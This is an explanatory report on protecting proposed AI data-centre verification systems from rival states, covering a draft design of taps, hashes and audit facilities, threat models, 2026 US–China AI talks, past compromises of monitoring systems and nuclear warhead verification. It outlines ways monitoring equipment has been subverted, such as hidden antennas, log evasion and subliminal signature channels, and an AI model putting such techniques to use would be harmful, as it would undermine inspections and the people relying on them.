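# Securing AI verification systems against attack by rival states

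## What AI verification involves and who might attack it

AI verification means checking whether a state or company follows agreed rules about how it trains and uses artificial intelligence. Proposals focus on data centres because training and running the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and a building full of them is comparatively hard to hide. Between allies, or between a company and its own regulator, the checking can rely on courts, paperwork and some trust. Rival states have little of this, so each would want monitoring equipment inside the other's data centres, near the other's most carefully guarded secrets. Intelligence services would have strong reasons to attack that equipment, so designers have to treat any verification system as a target from the start.

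### One request, from the user to the verdict

Suppose two rival states agree that large data centres may run only approved models, meaning those that have passed an agreed set of safety tests. Each state then has to check that the other complies. The operator is the state, together with its companies, that runs the data centre being inspected; technical papers call it the prover. The verifier is the rival state, or a body acting for it, that does the checking. Because the agreement binds both states, each has both roles.

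Nobody has yet built a complete AI verification system. Naci Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has published a fairly detailed design as a working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, and asked specialists to point out its flaws. The draft traces a single request through the whole system, which helps explain the parts.

When a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, the request travels over a cable to a group of servers, where a model produces a summary that returns along the same cable. A network tap is a device on that cable that copies the traffic so that someone can record or hash it. It copies everything as one continuous stream, without separating the user's request from file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' data.

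The tap computes a hash of each stretch of the stream, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Only the hashes leave the building, and both states store them. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else. A hash that one side hands over in advance is called a commitment. The operator cannot later swap the data behind it unnoticed, because the substitute would produce a different hash. The operator keeps the readable data, or the means to reproduce them, and writes a manifest of what each stretch contained and what the servers were doing at the time.

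Some weeks later the verifier picks a few hashes at random, including the one for the stretch with the contract. The operator must now feed the matching data into an audit facility, a sealed set of computers inside its own site. Only a short verdict leaves the facility, so the verifier does not see the data. Each state has its own computing system there, which is part of its trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for that state's security to hold. Cankaya gives each state a separate system because he thinks it is nearly impossible for rival states to trust the same chip.

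Both systems then check the data against the commitment, reassemble the request and the answer, and run the declared model again on the same input to see whether it gives the recorded output, a step called re-execution. They then screen the result, checking whether the computation was training or ordinary use, whether the model is on the approved list, and whether the agreement forbids this use. If the two systems reach the same verdict, the facility releases it to both states. If nothing is wrong, the verdict needs to contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about, and the contract never leaves the site.

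An audit can also stop early. If the operator cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the commitment, the operator fails the audit outright. If re-execution gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model or its settings, but a technical fault could have the same effect, so the two states have to investigate. If the two computing systems disagree, no verdict is released and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

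Cankaya designed the system to collect a great deal of evidence. He considers coarser measures, such as the total amount of computing used to train a model, too weak for rules about which models may run and for what, because an operator could satisfy them and still cheat. Detailed records also let the verifier apply better screening software years later. But the operator has to keep a large store of readable traffic, or be able to regenerate it, and this would attract thieves. States that accepted cruder rules could collect less evidence, and Cankaya asks his readers whether he is attempting too much.

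### Threats in both directions

A dishonest operator wants to break the rules undetected. Cankaya assumes the worst case, a government working with all its domestic companies, with some of the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world and physical possession of the building. He thinks the hardest violation to catch is an approved model doing forbidden work. The operator has to keep the equipment producing plausible evidence of compliance, because the verifier would notice if the monitors were switched off and the hashes stopped arriving. That evidence also has to survive later checks.

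A dishonest verifier wants what the site holds. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, come first, because whoever copies them has the model. Program code, training data and users' data are also worth stealing. So is plain knowledge of the site: where the cables run, when the guards change and which doors are weak would all help a later break-in by other means. Cankaya sees three ways out for stolen data:

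- the fibre that legitimately carries hashes to the verifier;
- a side channel, meaning an unintended physical path for information such as timing, radio emission or power draw;
- inspectors or guards whom the verifier has recruited.

The operator receives a copy of everything sent out over the fibre, so anyone stealing information that way risks being caught. Cankaya suggests guarding against disloyal inspectors by using teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

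Either attacker could act before the system is running, by tampering with parts at the factory, interfering during construction or replacing an installed device. Both could also rehearse in secret on a replica and try only the attacks that worked there. Cankaya concedes this, but points out that an attacker would have to get through every layer of the real system at once, on every attempt. Both sides presumably want to avoid exposure, which favours the defender.

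Some attackers would aim to sabotage rather than steal or deceive. The operator or the verifier might do so to escape an agreement it regrets. A state outside the agreement might do so to set two rivals against each other. It could interrupt the data centre's work through the monitoring equipment, or cause faults that look like cheating. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, so a saboteur's forgeries may not need to be very convincing.

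Information security classifies losses as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these categories to AI systems in general, where confidentiality means keeping weights, training data, user inputs and outputs secret; integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model, its data or the machines; and availability means that the system works when people need it. In verification, two parties have a stake in each of these properties, and they stand to lose different things.

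| | What the operator can lose | What the verifier can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Weights, code, user data or knowledge of the site's weak points reach a rival | The operator learns in advance which records the verifier will sample |
| Integrity | Altered equipment produces evidence of a violation that never happened | Altered equipment reports compliance while forbidden work goes on |
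| Availability | Monitoring equipment slows or stops the data centre | Hashes and verdicts stop arriving |

Banerjee and Aarne think that the market already protects availability fairly well, because a company loses revenue and customers in an outage, but that integrity gets too little attention. Their reasoning about availability applies to the operator's servers but not to the verifier's sensors. The operator loses nothing when those sensors fail, and would welcome the failure if it had something to hide.

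The protections can also conflict. Releasing a verdict only when both computing systems agree protects the operator's confidentiality, because a corrupted machine on the verifier's side cannot send out arbitrary data. But the same rule lets either side block a verdict by making its own machine disagree. Deliberate faults can also carry information, one bit at a time, so Cankaya wants the two states to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before becoming suspicious.

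### How much risk the equipment adds

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could get into a system, alter it or extract information from it. These points include cables, maintenance visits, software updates and the people who carry the updates in. Any new device enlarges the attack surface.

The useful test of verification equipment is how much risk it adds to a site that is already a target. A data centre that holds valuable weights is a target whether or not anyone inspects it, and spies can already go after its staff, suppliers and network connections. It would therefore be misleading to blame the equipment for every risk at the site, and it would be unreasonable to require equipment that adds no attack surface.

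Cankaya requires that the verification system not "lower the security standard of the monitored facility". The system's own security should also be at least as good as the data centre's, and it should hold against both the data centre's owner and the verifier. These two requirements are not quite equivalent. In an example with invented figures, a rival has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year without any verification. If the new equipment opens a separate path with a 1 per cent chance of success, the total rises to 10.9 per cent (1 − 0.90 × 0.99). If the new path is as hard as all the existing ones together, at 10 per cent, the total rises to 19 per cent. Equipment that merely matches the site's standard could therefore nearly double the risk. Cankaya rules this out separately by asking that the system add no significant risk of exposure, but two governments would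 have to negotiate what counts as "significant".

The calculation treats the paths as independent, but they may not be. A guard recruited by the verifier could open several at once. The equipment might also reduce some of the risks that existed before it was installed. Cankaya's design includes sensors for suspicious radio and acoustic signals, continuous monitoring of who enters and what they touch, and random hardware inspections, any of which might catch a spy with no connection to the agreement. At a badly protected site, even quite poor monitoring equipment might not make security noticeably worse, but its flaws would matter more if the site's protection later improved.

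Cankaya wants a system that states can fit to existing AI hardware within weeks or months, at under 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally under 1 per cent. These requirements rule out waiting for a new generation of specially secured chips and leave little time to find faults before installation.

### The strongest attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, provides the scale commonly used for such threats. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, from OC1, which covers amateurs, to OC5, which covers the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. RAND describes an OC5 operation as roughly a thousand people, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working on one target for years with up to a billion dollars. They can also use resources that only a state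 has, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

RAND pairs these classes with five security levels. A system at Security Level 5 (SL5) could probably thwart OC5 operations, but is not guaranteed to. OC5 describes an attacker and SL5 a defence, although people sometimes use the labels interchangeably. RAND defines the level by the attacks it should stop, then suggests measures that might achieve it.

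Cankaya's working assumption is that each side faces an OC5-class opponent. Verification gives these opponents advantages they lack in the problem RAND studied, which was how a developer can keep outsiders away from its weights. Under an agreement, one OC5 attacker supplies some of the equipment inside the building, and the other owns the building. A design that holds against the supplier may still fail against the owner, who can open an equipment cabinet at night.

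### How researchers have posed the problem

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, initiated a two-day workshop on these questions in Berkeley, California. About 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits attended, including Cankaya, who describes it in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Participants mostly agreed that the first thing to build is a system in which the operator declares its workloads and the verifier checks them using devices outside the AI chips and a cluster of computers that can send out very little data. This design does not require either side to trust the other's chips.

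Participants discussed security at length. They warned that people easily underestimate what great powers can do in cyberspace, and they went through specific ways in which the equipment must avoid adding attack surface. They identified two key difficulties: transferring confidential data into the secure facility, and keeping people physically away from sensitive components on both sides. Cankaya and his co-authors also found a possible conflict between SL5 and network taps over encrypted traffic. They do not explain why, but the likely reason is that a very secure site would encrypt as much of its internal traffic as it could, while an auditor needs that traffic in readable form.

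*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 overview by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Together they are meant to provide redundancy, so that a cheater who defeats one approach still faces the others. The overview acknowledges that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attack. Operators may also worry about each additional sensor, because it is another foreign device at their site even though it improves the verifier's chance of catching cheating. How many layers a state will accept probably depends on whether designers can add them without creating new ways for data to leak.

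The evidence for all of this is still thin. Cankaya calls the threat-model part of his own draft under-developed, and the workshop produced plans for small demonstrations rather than results. Cankaya also reports that mainland China has essentially no community working on treaty verification for AI. This matters for an agreement between rivals because a design that only one side has examined will not reassure the other.

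### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are not yet close to installing such equipment. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, as President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended, the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), is substantively the same and describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits, an incident channel and another round in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the date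 of that round as 27 November.

The announcements went a little further in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters on 20 November that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them.

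Bessent said more concretely the same day that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

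None of these US–China arrangements, as reported up to late November, provides for on-site technical checks. The proposed exchange on testing comes nearest, but no report of it mentions access to the other side's machines. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a mechanism for reporting incidents. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the incident channel would last only if it protected sensitive information adequately. A device on the servers' network cable would raise far more concern about sensitive information than an incident channel does.

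The Berkeley participants disagreed about whether working verification equipment would change governments' minds. Some thought it would, because people who argue for racing ahead usually appeal to the fear that the other side would cheat on any limit. Others thought governments currently prefer acceleration for reasons of their own, and that the mere possibility of verification would not change that. Cankaya argues for doing the engineering now because leaders who did change their minds might have very little time, and would need a system that people had already tried to break.

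## Monitoring systems that were hacked or used for spying

No AI verification system exists yet, so the nearest evidence of how one might be attacked comes from older kinds of monitoring. Weapons inspections and police wiretaps also put equipment or people inside places that somebody wants to keep private, and both have attracted spies. Four cases have enough of a public record to compare. In Iraq in the 1990s, equipment belonging to weapons inspectors was apparently used for spying outside their mandate. In The Hague in 2018, outsiders tried to break into an inspectorate. In Greece in 2004, and later in the United States, outsiders got into systems built for the police. These cases call for different defences. Better passwords would not have prevented the spying in Iraq, and the inspectorate in The Hague became a target even though it had not exceeded its mandate.

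### Iraq: an inspector exceeds the mandate

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and keep it from rebuilding them. From 1993, UNSCOM monitored weapons plants and research sites with video cameras, eventually at more than 300 locations. At first the cameras recorded onto tapes, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

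Gellman (1999), in a report for The Washington Post, wrote that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations. The antennas intercepted microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Aircraft and satellites have trouble picking up these links because they run in a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop, but a relay station in the right place can pick them up easily. The intercepted messages were ordinary military traffic of no use to the inspectors. Gellman's sources said the United States had not told UNSCOM's successive chairmen, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, about the eavesdropping. Officials told him they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and accepted it because the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery seemed unlikely.

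Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials, and not everyone accepted his account. Ekeus told him that Iraqi counter-intelligence agents constantly took the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the White House and the State Department would not comment directly.

The US government did confirm a separate operation, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about and had requested. It used scanners to intercept radio messages from the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons from the inspectors. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts that the United States gave UNSCOM the information about disarmament and kept the rest. American officials blamed Iraq for this, since the same services guarded both the weapons and President Saddam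 Hussein. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that the information had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. If the reports were right, an operation that the inspectors had approved seriously harmed the country they were inspecting.

Several people noticed signs of the hidden antennas before the press did. UNSCOM's own technical staff detected unexplained radio bursts whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted signals and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. British intelligence intercepted his message and asked its American counterpart about it in May 1997 but, according to Gellman's sources, got no explanation.

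It is hard to say how much damage the spying did on its own. By the time the reports appeared, Iraq had blocked inspections, and UN staff had left the country just before the bombing of December 1998. But Iraq had claimed for years that the inspections were a cover for espionage, and the claim now looked at least partly true. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The Security Council later replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC.

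*Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) sets out a UN panel's proposed remedies. The panel wanted the UN to employ more of the staff itself and borrow fewer from governments, to write specifications for all monitoring equipment, including the power units, and to buy new technology independently. It said governments could give intelligence to the inspectors, but the relationship should be "one-way only". Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, drew only a quarter of his team of 270 from UNSCOM and recruited from 44 countries, the Mail & Guardian reported. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, agreed that states must not use inspections for spying. But it thought a ban on two-way sharing would go too far, since inspectors who found a suspicious machine, for example, had routinely asked the supplier's government about it.

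Two rivals that check each other directly cannot adopt all of this, because they have no neutral employer for the technicians. They would have to rely more on the specifications and on the operator's right to check each device against them. The one-way rule would be easier to keep, because the verifier could use its own intelligence to decide which records to audit and still receive only a verdict. But the institute's objection would also apply here. A verifier might want to ask the manufacturer about an unfamiliar chip, so the agreement would have to say which details an inspector may pass on.

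### The Hague: an outsider attacks the inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the worldwide ban on these weapons. It is based in The Hague and relies on accredited laboratories in several countries. Russian officers allegedly tried to hack the OPCW, although Russia is a member.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* gives the fullest account of the operation against the OPCW. Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports on 10 April 2018. Three days later they parked a hired car at a hotel next to the OPCW building, with the boot facing it. The boot held equipment for getting into the OPCW's wifi, identifying its users and capturing their login details. An antenna was hidden under a jacket.

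Dutch military intelligence had noticed the men on 11 April during routine counter-intelligence work, and information from a foreign partner helped it establish that they were preparing a hack. It stopped the operation while the equipment was running and escorted all four out of the country the same day. They had bought train tickets to Switzerland, and one of their laptops contained research on an OPCW-accredited laboratory in Spiez that investigates chemical weapons. The Netherlands did not immediately prosecute them because it considered the operation a military rather than a police matter, according to The Star's *Four men believed to have spied on MH 17 caught* (2018). The Netherlands published the details in October, on the day the United States announced related charges. A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed the allegations as "big fantasies" (DutchNews.nl, 2018).

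The Dutch government says that it stopped the men before they got into the OPCW's systems. If so, the attempt did the OPCW little harm, but the choice of targets suggests that a state that wants to learn what inspectors have found, or to interfere with it, may do better to attack their offices and laboratories than the site they inspect. An AI verifier's headquarters and equipment suppliers therefore need protection as well as the devices in the data centre. The OPCW also relied on its host country's counter-intelligence service to stop the attack. A new verification body would need a host equally able and willing to protect it, perhaps against the host's own allies.

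### Athens and the American carriers: an outsider takes over someone else's access

Many countries require telephone companies to be able to copy a suspect's calls for the police, a function called lawful interception. This function is useful to spies because they would otherwise have to build much of it themselves.

Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, used exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Some basic parts of Ericsson's interception software came preinstalled. To use the interception function, operators had to pay millions of dollars for further hardware, software and passwords, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006). *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how intruders got the function working for themselves by planting their own software, which investigators eventually found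 in four exchanges.

IT World Canada's *A case of wiretapping gone awry* reports that the tapping lasted from just before the Athens Olympics of August 2004 until March 2005. The more than 100 targets included the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, the mayor of Athens, senior military officers, journalists and an employee of the US embassy. The intruders had to return from time to time to update the list of numbers, and they kept these visits out of the logs.

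The prime minister learned of the tapping on 10 March 2005, and the public learned of it early the next year. Vodafone's chief executive had ordered the software removed, and later explained that the company had to react immediately. Removing it stopped the eavesdropping but probably also kept investigators from seeing who came back to use the software. Spinellis later wrote that he and Prevelakis had found both logging and procedures severely lacking. These accounts do not identify the culprits. The list of targets would suit an intelligence service, but it does not prove that a state was responsible.

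The American case is much larger, and investigators have attributed it more firmly. In autumn 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of major US carriers and possibly the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That November the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied "certain information" that was subject to court-ordered requests. The agencies did not specify whether this information included recorded calls. Reuters later reported, citing US officials, that the hackers had stolen "telephone audio intercepts" (*US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, published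 by CNA), but did not say whether the police had made the recordings.

In December 2024 a senior FBI official confirmed that the intruders had reached the wiretap environment, but said it was one of several targets and not always the way in. At two companies they had explored other parts of the network before moving on to the wiretap system, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). Those two companies would therefore have been breached even without wiretap systems. The wiretap systems still made the breaches worse, because they contained information about police surveillance.

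Later reports describe a longer and wider campaign. It began in 2019 or earlier, took American authorities about five years to uncover and targeted more than 80 countries, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Some officials and companies said they had dealt with the intrusion, but Senator Mark Warner, a former telecommunications executive, said in December 2025 that he believed the hackers were still inside. T-Mobile fared better than most because it detected the hackers early. Its security chief and three colleagues physically cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*.

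Two disclosures in 2026 concerned older weaknesses. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a congressional investigation, which found that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States after regulators had acted against them. One carrier's network appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though the investigators did not allege that its employees took part. In November, Bloomberg and Reuters described a 2022 report that CISA had commissioned and kept from the public, which warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks. Senator Ron Wyden said publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. But in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), two former officials said the hackers had not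 got in through SS7, an old signalling protocol whose flaws the report described. One of them said the hackers had used it for some early reconnaissance. Wyden may still be right that mandatory standards would have helped, but fixing SS7 alone would probably not have kept the hackers out.

### What changes if only hashes and verdicts leave the site

Wiretap systems are an imperfect guide to AI verification. They exist to deliver conversations to someone outside the telephone company, so whoever takes over the output can listen. An AI verification system could send out only hashes and verdicts, and an intruder who captured the cable to the verifier would then get no readable data. States should be reluctant to give up this advantage by sending the verifier readable records.

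The advantage depends on where the intruder gets in. In Cankaya's design, the network tap still copies everything on the cable, and the audit facility still handles readable data. The Athens intruders altered the exchanges that carried the calls. Someone who similarly altered the tap would have access to the traffic before the device hashed it, and would then need only a way to get it out.

On paper, a restricted output also protected Iraq, which had agreed to relays that carried pictures from known sites. If Gellman's account is right, the hidden antennas collected something quite different and bypassed the official channel. A limit on what a device is supposed to send does not limit what else it can pick up or transmit, so the operator needs to know what hardware is inside. Ekeus thought Iraq dismantled the stations often enough to have found any hidden antennas. If they were there, the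 dismantling did not reveal them, perhaps because the Iraqis had no trustworthy specification to compare the stations with.

Foreign spies also value surveillance records that contain no message content, because these could show which of their agents are being watched. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a breach of one of its networks, which held the phone numbers, internet addresses and routing information of people under surveillance, but not the contents of their calls. Investigators suspected hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, though the Wall Street Journal's sources stressed that this was preliminary. The FBI later classed the breach as a "major incident", as Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reported.

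In AI verification, the nearest equivalent is the verifier's list of hashes to audit. An operator who saw it early would know which periods of forbidden work were safe from inspection. The verifier can reduce this risk by randomly selecting the hashes as late as possible, so there is no list to steal until the operator has to be told anyway. The verifier's notes on past suspicions would still need protection.

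Several lessons from the telephone networks apply regardless of what a verification system sends out. Equipment should not contain functions that the agreement does not need, even if a licence or password supposedly keeps them switched off. The dispute over alleged backdoors in Nvidia chips is also about hidden functions. Monitoring devices should not be reachable from ordinary office or maintenance networks. After Salt Typhoon, US agencies and their partners advised carriers to manage their devices over a completely isolated network. In a data centre, the isolation should work in both directions, so that an intruder in the operator's network cannot reach the tap and an intruder in the tap cannot reach the servers.

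Logging should be easier to get right between rivals than inside one company. Many of the American systems had inadequate logs, and in Athens the intruders kept their activity out of the logs. Under Cankaya's design, both states store the hashes, so anyone falsifying the record would have to alter it on both sides. But these logs would not record a hidden radio transmitter, so both states would still need to search for one.

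These four cases show that some states will risk attacking a monitoring system when the information seems valuable enough. They don't show how often this happens, because successful operations may still be secret and inspections that nobody interfered with rarely make the news. The American officials who spoke to Gellman knew what exposure might do to arms control, but went ahead because they thought exposure was unlikely. An agreement on AI would have to make exposure likely enough to deter states from taking that risk.

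## How nuclear arms control handled equipment that neither side trusted

Like Iraq with the relay stations, American and Russian weapons scientists needed to know what a device built by someone else really does, but their problem was harder. They wanted an instrument that inspectors could point at a nuclear warhead, but after about thirty years of work they still have none that both sides accept.

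Past treaties mostly avoided the problem of untrusted equipment. According to Yan and Glaser's *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015), agreements between the United States and Russia relied on checking missiles, bombers and other delivery vehicles, and counted warheads only indirectly. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would need inspectors to confirm that each object sent for dismantlement is a real weapon. Otherwise a state could dismantle dummies and keep the weapons in a secret reserve. Radiation is the obvious evidence, because every nuclear weapon contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but a full radiation measurement would also reveal how the weapon is built. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), worry about such leaks has kept warhead checks out of practical use for more than fifty years.

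### Certification and authentication

The nuclear literature calls the inspected state the host and the checking state the inspector. They correspond to the operator and the verifier in AI. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, define the two kinds of confidence that an instrument must provide. Certification is the process by which the host satisfies itself that the instrument is safe to use near weapons and does not store or transmit secrets. Authentication is the process by which the inspector satisfies itself that the instrument works as expected and that nobody has rigged it. (In ordinary computing, authentication means checking a user's identity.)

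The host's checks and the inspector's checks interfere with each other. The host wants to open an instrument to certify it, perhaps without the inspector in the room, which gives the host an ideal opportunity to tamper with it. Once the instrument has measured a warhead, the inspector may want to take it apart to check that the result was genuine. The host will resist, because the instrument may still hold secret information about the warhead. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that no system has ever satisfied both parties at once.

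In the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia agreed that an inspector who wanted to bring equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble the equipment during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and it kept the equipment in its own storage between uses. According to Vavrek and colleagues, the inspector's own checks mainly confirmed that the detector responded to a known radioactive source, with little or no testing for tampering in the counter's software.

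Both sides could accept this because the instrument only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, and so could reveal few secrets.

### Hidden information in a genuine message

Even an instrument that sends only approved messages can leak secrets. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States was considering in 1978, in which sensors would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The Soviet Union would accept the sensors' messages only if they carried digital signatures that it could check and the United States could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, studied the proposal and found that the signatures themselves could carry hidden information through what he called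 a subliminal channel.

The trick works because many signature methods allow more than one valid signature for the same message. If a message has two, a rigged sensor can use the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. The host sees a correct message with a valid signature either way, while the sensor's maker, who knows the code, reads one hidden bit.

A sensor could reveal which of 1,000 silos it was in by leaking only ten bits, because ten bits can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different values. It could leak them in ten messages with two possible signatures each, or in a single message if the method allowed 1,024 valid signatures. If 100 missiles were hidden among the 1,000 silos, an attacker who knew which were occupied would have 100 targets instead of 1,000, so hiding the missiles would have achieved nothing.

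Some of the history is doubtful. A blog post, *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), points out that Simmons wrote about the episode about twenty years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. One of the blog's readers objected that SALT II, the arms treaty of the time, did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles. The reader suspected that Simmons had confused them with a later missile, the MX Peacekeeper, but the mathematics does not depend on which missile it was.

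The usual defence is to allow the device only one correct output for any input. The hashes in Cankaya's design meet this condition, because given data have only one correct hash. The design also keeps timestamps out of the network tap's messages, because nobody could check the last digits of a very precise time, and a rigged tap could hide data in them. Instead, each state records when it receives a hash.

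### Inside an information barrier

Since the early 1990s, the main proposal for warheads has been the information barrier, a sealed system that takes a full measurement, keeps it secret, and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. The best-known example is the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), built by Sandia.

A TRIS measurement uses a sodium iodide crystal placed near the object. A gamma ray that hits the crystal produces a flash of light, and the more energy the ray deposits, the brighter the flash. A light sensor turns each flash into an electrical pulse. An analyser sorts the pulses by size and counts them to produce a spectrum, which shows how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. The spectrum depends on the object's materials, their amounts and their arrangement, so the inspector must not see it.

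Two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure process the data. Engineers call them the red side and the black side, after the convention of separating circuits that carry secrets (red) from those that do not (black). The software reduces the spectrum to counts in a few broad energy bands. TRIS needs only 16 of these counts, which *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) calls remarkable. TRIS compares them with a template, which consists of 16 counts from a trusted reference warhead, and reports a match or a mismatch.

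Kütt and Glaser built a similar device with 12 bands and published its test. If *M* is the measured count in a band and *T* the template's count, the device calculates

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

which means that it works out the fraction for each band and adds up the results. A band in which the template has 10,000 counts and the object 10,200 contributes 200² / 10,000 = 4. With 10,500 counts it would contribute 25. If the total exceeds an agreed limit, the object fails. The two states would have to negotiate the limit, because genuine warheads of one type differ slightly in age and manufacture. A generous limit would let more dummies pass, and a strict one would reject more real weapons.

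The template has to come from a weapon that the inspector believes is genuine, for example one picked at random from a deployed missile while the inspector watches. Someone then has to store the template, which is itself secret.

The Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET), which Brookhaven National Laboratory began developing in the late 1980s, does not need a stored secret. It uses a more precise detector, made of very pure germanium, to check whether an object has certain attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The states have to agree on the attributes and thresholds beforehand. Attribute measurements tend to take hours, while template systems need minutes. A lump of plutonium that met every threshold would also pass, even if it had never been part of a weapon. CIVET's designers wrote their own software and did not use a general-purpose operating system, which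 left less code to check.

Later systems became more complicated. In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on measuring plutonium from weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) had contributors from American laboratories, Russian institutes and the IAEA, which shows that the cooperation was real. The system that American researchers built for the initiative used five computers to measure six attributes. Its successor ran a version of Windows XP, although the barrier itself was a simple 8-bit chip. Kütt and Glaser note that people on nearly every project praised simplicity but few projects achieved it. The barrier had shifted the problem from the warhead to the measuring equipment, which was becoming harder to inspect.

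### Making the box easier to trust

In 2007, Britain and Norway began the first project in which a state with nuclear weapons and one without developed an information barrier together. In a joint design, each side knows from the start what should be inside the device, so an unexpected part is easier to notice. In June 2009 they tested two prototypes at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector without nuclear weapons. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) described this as the first field test of the project's technology. One of the project's devices detected cobalt-60, a substitute for weapon material, and a later one measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The partners also published their circuit diagrams and software so outsiders could look for faults.

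An individual instrument may not follow its published design, and random selection reduces this risk. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which the inspector supplies *n* copies of the instrument, and the host picks two at random to use interchangeably and takes the rest apart. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies.

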